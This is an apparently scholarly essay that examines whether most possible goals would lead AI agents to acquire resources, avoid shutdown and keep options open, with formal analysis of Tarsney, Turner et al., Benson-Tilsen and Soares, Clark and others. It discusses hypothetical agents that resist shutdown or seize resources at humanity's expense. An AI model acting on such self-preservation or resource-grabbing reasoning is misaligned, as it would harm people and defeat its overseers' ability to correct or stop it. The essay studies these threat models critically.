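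In 1992, Brian Hunt, Tim Sauer and James Yorke introduced a substitute for null sets, called prevalence. They call a set of goals shy if there is some way to perturb goals randomly so that, from any starting goal, the probability of landing in the set is zero. (More exactly, some measure that is positive and finite on some compact set gives zero to every shifted copy of the shy set.) A property is prevalent if the goals that lack it form a shy set. With finitely many outcomes, shy sets are exactly the sets of zero volume.

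For example, indifference between candy and chocolate is still exceptional when the list of outcomes is infinite. We perturb a goal by adding a random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to candy's utility alone. For any starting goal, exactly one amount produces a tie, and the probability of drawing it is zero. The goals with such a tie are therefore shy.

Prevalence is useful for that kind of claim, but it isn't a probability and can conflict with one. For example, the set of goals whose average squared utility approaches 1 is shy, because if we add the same random amount t to every utility, at most two values of t can put a given goal in the set. The same is true of the goals whose average squared utility approaches 4, so prevalence classes both kinds of goal as exceptional, even though each has probability one under some ordinary measure. Prevalence also can't distinguish a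 claim true of 2/3 of goals from one true of 1/3, and because it is defined by adding utilities, a shy set may not stay shy after a nonlinear change of coordinates. I would use it to check whether a coincidence such as a tie is negligible, but not to estimate how agents will behave.

### Families from wide to narrow

For a finite list of outcomes, we can order the candidate families of measures by the strength of their assumptions. The widest family contains all probability distributions over goals, including those that put all the probability on a single goal, so a claim is robust in it only if it holds for every goal.

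The next family contains the full-support measures, which give positive probability to every set of goals with positive volume and so rule out no region of the goal space. This requirement is weak, since a full-support measure can still give a huge region a probability of one in a trillion. By the proof above, if the goals that satisfy a claim and the goals that don't both have positive volume, the probability of the first set can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, depending on the measure.

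Permutation invariance adds a lot more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it to define a randomly generated goal. Such a goal assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each outcome in a finite list of at least three, and the distribution it is drawn from must meet three conditions.

- It is symmetric, which is Tarsney's word for permutation-invariant.
- It is regular, which is the full-support condition.
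- It is almost surely non-uniform, meaning that goals that give every outcome the same utility have probability zero. ("Uniform" here describes a goal and not a distribution.)

Tarsney defends all three as ways to express ignorance about an agent's goal. If we know nothing about the goal, we have no reason to favour one outcome over another or to rule any goal out. A system that values every outcome equally has, in effect, no goal, so it hardly counts as an agent. Such goals have zero volume, so any measure with a density already gives them probability zero, and the third condition matters only for measures that put a lump of probability on them. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniform, because ignorance doesn't clearly justify either assumption.

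The symmetry condition is the one to question, because it makes the strong assumption that no two outcomes are more alike than any other two. Even when we know nothing about the agent, we usually know that some outcomes resemble each other, as the candy wrappers did. A weaker version would allow swaps only between outcomes we can't tell apart in advance.

The IID measures are the narrowest of the four families. Under them, knowing how much an agent wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much it wants another. Under a permutation-invariant measure, one high utility can make us expect others, because some agents might like most outcomes while others dislike most of them. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for an infinite list of outcomes, every permutation-invariant measure is equivalent to picking a distribution at random and then drawing each utility independently from it, though this need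 not be true for short lists.

We can see what each family settles by comparing the original candy problem with one in which the agent chooses between the candy and a fair coin flip between the chocolate and the hug. Under a permutation-invariant measure, candy beats the coin flip for the third of goals that rank it first and loses for the third that rank it last. For the remaining third, candy wins if its utility is more than halfway from the worst outcome's to the best's. If that happens with probability q, candy wins for (1 + q)/3 of all goals. Permutation invariance doesn't fix q, so the share can be anything strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

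Requiring independence doesn't narrow this range. If each utility is the tenth power of an independent uniform number, most outcomes are poor and a few are very good. The middle outcome is usually close to the worst, q is about 0.12, and candy wins for about 37% of goals. If we subtract each utility from 1, most outcomes are good, q is about 0.88, and candy wins for about 63%. Higher powers bring the shares as close to 1/3 and 2/3 as we like.

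| Family | What it adds | Waiting is best in the candy problem | Candy beats the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions | Nothing | Any share from 0 to 1 | Any share from 0 to 1 |
| Full-support | No region of goals has probability zero | Any share between 0 and 1 | Any share between 0 and 1 |
| Permutation-invariant | Swapping outcomes changes nothing | 2/3 | Any share between 1/3 and 2/3 |
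| Independent and identical | Utilities are unrelated | 2/3 | Any share between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Independent and uniform (one measure) | Every utility from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last three rows cover only measures with a density and full support, so that each family lies inside the one above it. "Between" excludes the endpoints.

Symmetry settles the first question, which depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes, but not the coin flip, which also depends on how far apart the utilities are. This is a serious gap because real decisions nearly always involve uncertainty about results, and Tarsney runs into it when comparing situations by power. Other restrictions, such as a simplicity prior or the distribution that training induces, are possible, but they replace the symmetry between outcomes with an assumption about where goals come from.

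### When the measures in a family disagree

We could report the range. Imprecise probability represents a person's uncertainty with a set of measures and gives each claim a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values that the measures assign to it (or approach). For the coin flip these are 1/3 and 2/3. The range includes 1/2, so the family doesn't settle whether most goals favour the candy. For the original problem, both numbers are 2/3.

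Many people think a range like this is an evasion. *What makes a probability question “well-defined”? (Part II)* defends the view that asking for a probability means asking for a best guess from the information we have, so if the event is meaningful, we can never decline for lack of information. In the LessWrong discussion of Bertrand's paradox, a commenter made a similar point with a bet that doesn't affect the outcome. You win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Almost anyone would accept, and the commenter took this to reveal an underlying probability.

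Accepting the bet reveals very little about that probability. It makes sense in terms of expected money if the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion, which nearly every view on AI risk allows. To get a single number, we would have to find the price at which a person switches from buying a bet to selling it. The critic admitted to having some implied probabilities but said they were reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing further away, which is how someone with a range of probabilities would behave.

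Such reluctance can lose you money, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose your range for the coin-flip question is 1/3 to 2/3, and you judge bets by the worst case in that range. I offer you a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if a randomly drawn goal favours the candy. You refuse, since the ticket might be worth only 33 cents. I then offer a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the goal doesn't favour the candy, and you refuse for the same reason. Together the tickets would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar for certain. Anyone with a single probability would have bought at least one.

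You could avoid the loss by buying both, if you knew both offers were coming. But this is still a good objection to using ranges without a sensible decision rule, and people have to make decisions about AI before anyone agrees on a measure. They can take a weighted average over the measures in a family, which gives them a single number to act on.

Taking a weighted average over measures doesn't make the claim about most goals more robust. Someone who puts 90% of their weight on the tenth-power measure and 10% on its mirror image will say that candy beats the coin flip for about 40% of goals. Someone with the opposite weights will say 60%. Both can bet consistently, but they disagree about what most goals favour because they started with different weights.

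## Testing the claim that long-horizon goals favour acquiring resources

People who weight goals differently can still agree on a claim that holds for every goal. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every goal in a class. No measure over that class can then reverse the comparison. The menu with both candy and chocolate was an example, because the extra choice had no downside. If having more resources always worked like having a longer menu, Omohundro's claim about resources wouldn't need a measure.

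### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney extends the menu argument to decisions that involve chance. Each strategy an agent could follow from some point onward produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. We can therefore describe the agent's position by the set of lotteries available from it. The agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a strong position offers every lottery that a weak position does. Whatever the agent wants, the best lottery in the weak position is also available in the strong one, so the strong position is at least as good. Under Tarsney's Proposition 1, if the strong position also offers a lottery that the weak one lacks, a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose the strong position than the weak one.

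The proof separates the weak position's set from the extra lottery with a flat boundary. Such a boundary exists because an agent can toss a coin to decide between strategies, so the set contains every mixture of its members and is convex. The tilt of the boundary gives utilities under which the extra lottery beats everything in the weak position, and it still does if we change the utilities slightly. The strong position is therefore strictly better for a region of goals with positive volume, while no goal makes the weak one strictly better. If agents break ties at random, they choose the strong position more than half the time under every full-support measure, symmetric or not.

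However, agents may choose the menu with candy and chocolate only slightly more than half the time. Under a permutation-invariant measure without ties, half of agents strictly prefer this menu and the rest are indifferent, so 3/4 choose it if the indifferent agents split evenly. A full-support measure that puts nearly all its weight on candy lovers lowers that share to just above 1/2.

Proposition 2 covers positions that improve the agent's chances of getting anything it might want. For example, a weak position might give the agent candy, chocolate or a hug, each with probability 1/3. In the strong position, the agent can pick one to get with probability 1/2, and the other two have probability 1/4 each. Moving to the strong position raises the agent's expected utility by a quarter of the difference between its favourite's utility and the average utility of the three. This gain is positive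 for every goal except one that values all three equally.

In general, Proposition 2 requires the weak position's lotteries to lie in the interior of the strong position's set, so an agent in the strong position can start from any of them and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is totally indifferent, it can take the best lottery in the weak position and shift some probability from its least favourite outcome to its favourite. It prefers the new lottery to everything the weak position offers. The result holds under every measure that gives total indifference probability zero, including one that puts all its weight on a single goal.

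Similar reasoning applies to information. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Tarsney explains that the agent can plan to act as it would have in ignorance, whatever it learns, and so keep the lottery it had before. Learning can therefore add lotteries but not remove any. If one of two boxes contains chocolate and the agent may open only one, looking inside first raises its chance of choosing the right box from 1/2 to 1. An agent that wants the empty box gains just as much. But the information has to be free, and the outcomes can't include whether the agent looked, since an agent that enjoys surprises might prefer not to look.

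### Absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no position is better for any goal. An agent that can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 99% does nearly as well, losing at most 1% of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes.

Suppose an agent in the weak position above, where each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3, can gamble on getting absolute power. The gamble succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, the agent gets its least favourite outcome. If its favourite outcome has utility 1, its least favourite 0 and the other m, then staying put has expected utility (1 + m)/3 and gambling has expected utility s. Since m lies between 0 and 1, every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes gambles if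 s is above 2/3, and none does if s is below 1/3.

The answer depends on the measure when s is between those values. If s is 1/2, the agent gambles when m is below 1/2, which is true for half of goals if utilities are independent and uniform. The tenth-power measure from the coin-flip example raises that share to about 88%, and its mirror image lowers it to about 12%.

The agent's starting position matters too. If it already has a 95% chance of its favourite outcome, it won't gamble unless s is at least 0.95. Tarsney therefore expects absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or seeking power has very serious drawbacks. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying would rule out a quiet life, he thinks we may learn little from the results.

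### Whether these results are trivial

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value a tautology, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without drawbacks. He says that birthday candles without drawbacks would be valuable too, but nobody concludes that superintelligent AI will carry them. If power instead means having more options, Gallow doubts that it is always valuable, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent you for having them.

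Tarsney replies that Proposition 2 also implies that every agent that isn't totally indifferent would accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. In the example where the strong position raises the probability of an agent's favourite outcome from 1/3 to 1/2, every such agent would accept a 10% risk of its worst outcome to get there.

There is always some level of risk that all these agents would accept. We can rescale every goal so that its best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0, which doesn't change the agent's choices. The advantage of the strong position then varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of goals and is always positive, so its minimum is also positive. A small enough risk lowers expected utility by less than this minimum, whatever the goal.

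This is a good reply to the charge of tautology, and it also distinguishes candles from general-purpose power. Candles don't improve an agent's chances of getting a hug, so they don't satisfy the condition of Proposition 2. But this leaves open whether real resources do. Tarsney says that the link to money, energy and computing power is weaker than the link to information, because only a highly idealized version of these resources would help with every end. He also says that real options will rarely if ever satisfy the conditions of either proposition, because nearly every choice rules something out.

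An agent that mines an asteroid can no longer leave it untouched. If one of the outcomes is "the asteroid is untouched", mining removes a lottery, so it doesn't dominate leaving the asteroid alone. If the outcomes are complete histories, taking a resource always removes the histories in which the agent didn't take it, so dominance never applies. We get dominance only if we leave the act of acquisition out of the outcomes or consider only goals that don't depend on it.

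### A model of taking resources from somewhere

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that has to get its resources from somewhere in the universe. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action can change the region's state and use up or produce resources. The agent eventually stops, and its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

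The theorems concern a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that returns the resources it takes and at some point produces extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return the energy used to make them. The formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return at least what it used. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it takes only resources that the plan leaves unused.

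Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning its utility is the same whatever happens there. If the region contains a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal plan, then some optimal plan extracts resources from it, because adding the lunch leaves the other regions as they were and the agent loses nothing. This is their Theorem 1, and it shows only that the agent wouldn't mind taking the resources.

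Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without using anything from this region. If a compatible cheap lunch supplies the resources for a plan that gets more than u from the other regions, every optimal plan extracts resources from this region. This is because a plan that extracts nothing gets at most u from the other regions, plus a constant for this one. Combining the cheap lunch with the better plan gets more than u plus the same constant, so the plan that extracts nothing can't be optimal.

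An agent may extract resources from the region even if it cares about the region's state. Let D be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Theorem 3 shows that if the extra resources raise utility elsewhere by more than D, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. This is because extraction can lower the utility from the region by at most D, which is less than the gain elsewhere.

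Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue against the suggestion that a superintelligence would leave us alone because space contains so much more energy. Each square metre of land on Earth receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and they argue that an agent indifferent to us would take this energy as well as the energy in space, unless taking it used more resources than it yielded. This follows in their model partly because the agent can act in every region at every step and has no deadline. An agent with limited time or attention would have to choose where to act first.

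In their main example, each region contains bits that are 0, 1 or permanently spoiled. The agent can spoil a usable bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a usable bit. Its goal is to maximise the number of 1s, weighted by region. If people live in a region with weight zero and the other regions contain enough 0s, the agent spoils all the bits in the people's region, except possibly one. If their region has positive weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and either sets the others to 1 or spoils them for energy.

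Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that resources would flow into it. The arithmetic is right, and the objection also shows that Benson-Tilsen and Soares overstate their result when they write that, whatever its values, the agent won't leave the human region alone. If the human region has the highest weight and already consists entirely of 1s, the agent has no reason to touch it. But a large weight protects people only if the agent values final states there that they would want. An agent that puts a large weight on 1s in the human region will rearrange it even if the people there prefer 0s.

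The theorems hold for every goal that meets their conditions, but many measures give those goals no weight. Exact indifference to a region, like an exact tie between two sweets, has probability zero under any measure with a density. Theorem 3 avoids this problem, but it still assumes that utility is a sum over regions. With two regions that each have two possible states, there are four outcomes, and utility is a sum only if improving one region is worth the same whatever state the other is in. This condition is an exact equation, so the goals that satisfy it have zero volume among all goals over the four outcomes. Someone who applies the theorems to most goals needs a separate reason to expect agents to value regions independently, or nearly so.

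### Time, risk and enough

The model also has no penalty for delay, which is what makes Gallow's milk-fetching agent avoid hoarding. We can add one in a simple example. An agent has H steps and can make one unit of something it values at each step. It can instead spend the first step improving its equipment and make two units at every later step. Investing yields 2(H − 1) units instead of H, which is more whenever H is greater than 2. With 100 steps, an agent that invests gets 198 units instead of 100.

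Suppose there is no final step, but the agent values each unit g times as much as one produced a step earlier, where g is between 0 and 1. Producing immediately is worth 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). Investing is worth 2g/(1 − g), because the doubled output begins one step later. Investing is worth more if g is greater than 1/2.

Smaller improvements require a longer horizon. In general, an investment that takes c steps and multiplies output by r is worth making if H is greater than rc/(r − 1). For example, a one-step investment that raises output by 1% is worth making only if the agent has more than 101 steps.

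Now suppose the attempt to improve the equipment can fail, and that the agent then makes nothing. If the attempt succeeds with probability s, the expected output is 2s(H − 1). With 100 steps, this exceeds the 100 units the agent is certain to make without the attempt only if s is above 100/198, or about 0.505. More time lowers this threshold toward 1/2 but never below it. A larger improvement lowers it further. If success multiplied output by ten, the threshold would be just above 10%.

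These figures assume that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. The table shows the minimum chance of success other agents would need to try doubling their output, if they have 100 steps and failure leaves them with nothing.

| What the agent values | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| Total output | above 0.505 |
| Total output, up to a cap of 150 units | above 0.667 |
| The square root of total output | above 0.711 |
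| The logarithm of total output | won't accept any risk of failure |
| Total output, up to a cap of 50 units | won't accept any risk of failure |
| One unit as soon as possible | won't try even if success is certain |

An agent with a cap of 50 units is sure to reach it without investing, so investing can only hurt. With a cap of 1,000 units, it would behave like an agent without a cap, since neither plan produces that much. The effect of a cap therefore depends on whether the agent can reach it without extra resources. All the utilities in Tarsney's framework are bounded, because the list of outcomes is finite. Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, but it assigns minus infinity to zero output, so an agent can always want more and still refuse any risk of losing everything.

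An agent with a capped goal still wants reliability. If its machine has a 99% chance of producing the 50 units and a backup would raise this to 99.99%, the agent will want the backup and will accept up to about a 1% risk of losing everything to get it. More generally, if every plan either reaches the cap or produces nothing, the agent picks the plan most likely to reach the cap. It will then acquire resources only if doing so is more reliable than carrying on as before.

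### What doesn't depend on the thing valued

These calculations don't depend on what the units are. If the agent has 100 steps and wants as much as possible of something that better equipment can produce, investing is best whether it wants paperclips, diamonds or digits of π. If success is certain, investing is best however the agent values extra units, as long as it prefers more to fewer and doesn't mind when they arrive. Omohundro was right in the sense that 100% of the goals in this class favour investing, whatever probabilities we assign to the possible products.

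The share of all goals that belong to the class does depend on the measure. If the only outcomes are different numbers of paperclips and the measure is permutation-invariant, 198 paperclips are better than 100 for exactly half of goals, because swapping the two outcomes leaves the measure unchanged. Symmetry gives us reason to expect an agent to favour resources when they give it more options, as in Proposition 1, but no reason to expect it to want more of anything.

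The weight on long horizons depends on how we measure patience. If the discount factor g is uniform between 0 and 1, half of goals make the agent patient enough to invest. If instead 1/(1 − g), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, is uniform between 1 and 100, about 99% of goals do. Neither distribution seems more natural.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) conjectures, but does not prove, that agents which discount the future very little will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) limits the claim to agents with goals of broad scope. An agent that fetches coffee benefits from surviving only until it has fetched the coffee. A goal of broad scope gives an agent reasons to pursue means such as survival and resources on a much larger scale and for much longer. This restriction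 is sensible, but it means we can't infer how common resource-seeking will be until we know how common such goals are.

### From useful resources to catastrophe

Even if an agent wants more resources, it may not want them enough to harm anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue means such as resources to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

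In the production example, an agent with H steps gains H − 2 units by investing. If getting the equipment harms people, and the agent has this kind of scruple and counts the harm as a loss of 1,000 units, it invests only if it has more than 1,002 steps. With a long enough horizon, an agent that values total output will override any fixed penalty. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping, in which an agent can get enough of what it wants to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He asks why we should expect anyone to build and deploy such an agent.

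This is a fair question, but we can't answer it with a theorem about resources, because the answer depends on how agents trade human interests against their other goals. Thorstad lists familiar ways to block bad trades, including bounded utilities, risk aversion and moral constraints that forbid certain acts whatever the gain. The examples above suggest that the first two are less dependable than the third. A utility bound helps if the agent can reach it safely without taking anything from us. Risk aversion discourages gambles, but a risk-averse agent may seize resources if that is safer. A moral constraint blocks the forbidden act at any horizon, provided the agent has the constraint and applies it correctly.

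Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person can guarantee their choice only if the others can't block it. How often an agent's search for resources threatens people therefore depends on how much its goals conflict with theirs and on what they would do to stop it.

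### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. He argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. On the probabilistic version of this view, an action promotes a goal relative to an alternative if it makes success more likely than the alternative would.

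Getting extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this isn't alarming, because an agent will rarely have to choose between the two. Sharadin compares the claim to saying that Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison, whatever else he wants. That should worry us only if Brett has nothing else to eat. Sharadin suggests that we could keep agents from facing such a choice by guaranteeing them a basic income.

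He thinks the general claim is false for the comparison that bears on danger, which is between extreme and moderate resources. A million dollars is no better than one dollar if all you want is to buy a stick of gum right now, and it is worse if you want to be middle-class.

Sharadin is right that "useful for almost any goal" contains an unstated comparison. One of his examples, buying gum, has a low cap and a short horizon, so it falls outside the class of goals that favour investing. The other, wanting to be middle-class, is a goal about how many resources the agent has, so for this agent acquiring more isn't just a means. But an agent that wants as many digits of π as possible does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones. We can't determine which kind of goal is more common by listing examples of each or by noting that each kind has infinitely many members.

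Sharadin also says, citing Gallow, that picking goals at random doesn't produce a large majority that need extreme resources. Gallow's result depends on his measure, which spreads desires independently over whole worlds. A measure concentrated on long-lasting goals to produce as much of something as possible would give a different answer. The burden of proof is still on those who make the general claim, since they say it holds for almost any goal.

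The strength of a reason matters too. In the gum example, the corner store might be closed, and someone with a million dollars could persuade the owner to open it. Extreme resources then make success slightly more likely, but nobody would spend years getting rich to improve their chances of buying gum by 1%. Sharadin thinks that an agent's reasons to acquire extreme resources, if it has any, are probably very weak. That is plausible for goals an agent can almost certainly achieve already, but not for a goal like total output over a long horizon, where doubling production nearly doubles what the agent gets.

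### The cost of a possible shutdown

An agent that expects to produce things for a long time must also consider whether people will let it continue. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the possibility of shutdown lowers the value of pursuing a goal, and that we can show this without specifying a distribution over goals.

The argument starts from a goal that requires the agent to keep operating with the same objective for some length of time. People can switch the agent off or change its objective during that time. If they do so with probability v, and the agent loses L on average when they do, its expected loss is vL. Suppose an agent would make one unit per step for 100 steps, but there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off halfway. It loses 50 units if they do, so its expected output is 95. If the chance of shutdown rises to 20%, its expected output falls to 90.

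Clark attaches three conditions. The goal can't itself require people to exist and do well. The comparison has to hold fixed people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply to the agent and the amount the agent loses when they intervene. The agent also has to think that intervention would never correct a mistake in its goal or in how it pursues that goal. If the overseers who might switch off our agent would also prevent breakdowns that cost it 10 units on average, it would be better off with them, even though it is certain of what it wants.

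Under these conditions, Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning true almost by definition. This seems right, and the claim has the same form as the results about dominance. Clark also replies to Gallow that the argument doesn't depend on how we distribute probability over desires, so objections to any particular distribution don't affect it. This is correct for the direction of the effect, but Clark concedes that without a magnitude, the argument shows only that the agent has an incentive, and doesn't predict what it will do. In the example with a 10% chance of shutdown, avoiding shutdown is worth at most five units, so the agent would rather accept the risk than give up six units.

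The argument also doesn't establish how many goals it covers. Clark counts a goal as non-trivial only if the agent has to keep operating to achieve it. This excludes goals the agent can hand over to someone else or achieve by starting a process that runs without it. For example, an agent that wants only to start an avalanche doesn't mind being switched off once the snow is moving. We could choose a measure that puts nearly all its weight on goals like that, and most agents would then have no reason to avoid a later shutdown.

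## Testing the claim that most goals favour survival and open options

An agent that wants only to start an avalanche doesn't care whether it is shut down afterwards, and an agent that wants to destroy itself would welcome a shutdown. Dominance therefore can't show that every goal favours survival, and to show that most goals do, we have to compare the goals that favour survival with those that don't. The best-known method matches each goal that favours the option with fewer outcomes to at least one goal that favours the option with more.

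### The permutation argument

Suppose a goal in the candy problem has utilities of 10 for the candy, 5 for the chocolate and 0 for the hug, so taking the candy is best. If we swap the utilities of the candy and the chocolate, the chocolate gets 10 and waiting is best. Waiting is also best if we instead swap the utilities of the candy and the hug, because the hug then gets 10. The same two swaps work for any goal that ranks the candy first, so each of these goals has two counterparts that favour waiting.

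We never count the same counterpart twice. Repeating a swap undoes it, so one swap can't turn two different goals into the same goal. The two swaps can't produce the same goal either, because one puts the chocolate on top and the other puts the hug there.

Let p be the probability that the candy is strictly best under some permutation-invariant measure. Swapping the candy and the chocolate turns the set of goals that rank the candy first into the set that rank the chocolate first. The swap doesn't change the measure, so the chocolate is also strictly best with probability p. By the same argument, so is the hug. If ties have probability zero, the three probabilities add up to 1, so p is 1/3 and waiting is better than the candy for 2/3 of goals. If ties are possible, p is at most 1/3, so waiting is at least as good as the candy for at least 2/3 of goals.

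This proof relies only on the swaps leaving the measure unchanged, so it holds whether or not the utilities are independent and no matter how far apart they are.

### From independent rewards to orbits

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of swap as the basis for a theory of how optimal agents tend to behave in MDPs. The first version assumed IID rewards, but the version published in 2021 dropped this assumption and made its comparisons within orbits.

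A goal's orbit is the set of all goals we can get by permuting its utilities among the outcomes. The goal with utilities 10, 5 and 0 has an orbit of six goals, of which four favour waiting and two favour the candy. If a goal gives one outcome 1 and the others 0, its orbit has three goals, and two of them favour waiting. If a goal gives two outcomes 1 and the other 0, its orbit also has three goals, but only one favours waiting. The other two are indifferent because the candy ties with the best outcome the agent could get by waiting.

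A distribution over goals has an orbit too, which we get by permuting the outcomes in the whole distribution. Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree, not counting ties. A single goal is the special case of a distribution with all its probability on that goal.

This is a weak sense of "most", because an even split satisfies it. If the agent can choose only between one candy and one chocolate, most distributions favour the candy in this sense, and most also favour the chocolate. The theorems therefore add a clause about when the reverse comparison fails.

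The definition becomes stronger for a permutation-invariant measure. Permuting the outcomes leaves such a measure unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit and can't be an exception to the result. The orbit results therefore include the older IID results. They also carry over from utility functions to coherent preferences, as Turner showed in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, though not to preferences over histories that include the agent's own actions.

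### What the theorems require

In the running example of Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can't leave a room once inside. Each room has an entry state and two further states, and the agent can move back and forth between those two. In the right room it can also stay in either of them indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay in only one.

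Every route through the left room has a matching route through the right room. If a goal makes going left better, we can swap the reward of each state on the left with the reward of its match on the right, and going right becomes better. We can't do the reverse for every goal, because an agent may want to stay forever in the one state on the right whose match on the left it would have to leave.

Their Proposition 6.9 generalizes this to any finite MDP and any discount rate, under two conditions.

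- Some rearrangement of the states, which swaps pairs and leaves the rest alone, turns every route behind the smaller option into a route behind the larger one. The agent must spend the same discounted time in matching states.
- The agent can't reach the states behind either option except by choosing one of the two. Otherwise the swap could also raise the value of a third option and make that one best.

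In every orbit, the larger option is then more likely to be optimal under at least as many members as the smaller one is. The reverse comparison fails if the larger option also includes an unmatched route that is uniquely best for some goal. (A separate part of the proposition concerns rankings by power.)

Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy, and the candy problem shows why. Suppose waiting means spending one step in a waiting room, which has its own reward, and then having the chocolate or the hug for good. An agent that takes the candy spends all its remaining time in one state, and no route through the waiting room matches that. So the proposition doesn't apply if the agent discounts the future.

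The majority can reverse. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before. The agent then compares the candy's reward with the average of the waiting room's reward and the better of the other two rewards. If all four rewards are independent and uniform, waiting is best for 7/12 of goals. Now suppose each reward is 1 minus the tenth power of an independent uniform number, so that most rewards are close to 1 and a few are much lower. A low reward in the waiting room is enough to make waiting worse, and the candy is best for between 54% and 58% of goals. This measure is permutation-invariant, so the claim that most goals favour waiting isn't robust for agents this impatient.

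Thorstad describes the proposition as ranking shutdown below both rooms at every discount rate. But an agent has to pass through an entry state to use either room, so shutdown has no matching route, and the proposition doesn't cover it.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on results about agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the fraction of time it eventually spends in each state. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and the other patterns that could be best share no states with either set, then most distributions make the larger set at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. The candy problem meets these conditions, since the agent has one long-run pattern after taking the candy and two after waiting.

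Corollary 6.14 applies this to states in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any one of them and most distributions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in some other long-run pattern as to stay there. If it can reach a third, the reverse claim, that staying is at least as likely for most distributions, is false.

The claim is about where agents end up, so they may still pass through states where they tend not to stay. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room, which will tend not to idle forever at the exact centre but may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so the only way to avoid ending up there is to avoid shutdown altogether.

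The only fact about shutdown that the corollary uses is that the agent can't leave it, so the corollary also holds for any other state the agent can't leave. If a perfect world for humans were a single final state, most distributions, in this sense of "most", would favour ending up somewhere else too.

### Pac-Man and later deaths

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards for states. In their example, a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left.

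In this version, the game-over screen shows the final position of everything in the maze, so dying here and dying in another corner are different outcomes. The outcomes Pac-Man keeps open by avoiding a ghost therefore include later deaths. An agent may avoid one ghost only because it prefers the screen it would see if another ghost caught it.

The result therefore supports the claim that most goals favour avoiding a death that would leave the agent with only one outcome, but not the broader claim that they favour living as long as possible. The narrower claim still matters for people who want to switch off an AI, because an agent that wants to choose its own ending has a reason to resist an earlier shutdown.

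### One distribution can still favour shutdown

The theorems apply to every distribution over goals, but they only compare each distribution with its own permuted versions. The original distribution can be one for which the conclusion fails, so the theorems don't solve the problem of choosing a measure.

The lopsided measure from the candy problem is an example of this. It gives the candy's utility a wider range than the chocolate's or the hug's, and makes waiting best for only 1/3 of goals. The other two members of its orbit give the wider range to the chocolate and the hug respectively, and waiting is best for 5/6 of goals under each. Two of the three members therefore favour waiting, as the theorem requires, but someone with good evidence for the original measure should still expect most agents to take the candy.

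The average of 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 is 2/3, the same figure that every permutation-invariant measure without ties gives. The figures match because an equal mixture of all the members of an orbit is itself permutation-invariant, since swapping outcomes only reorders the members. Anyone who treats the share of an orbit as a probability is therefore making the same symmetry assumption as before.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They explain that "most" uses the counting measure on each orbit, so every member counts equally, but that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion, they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

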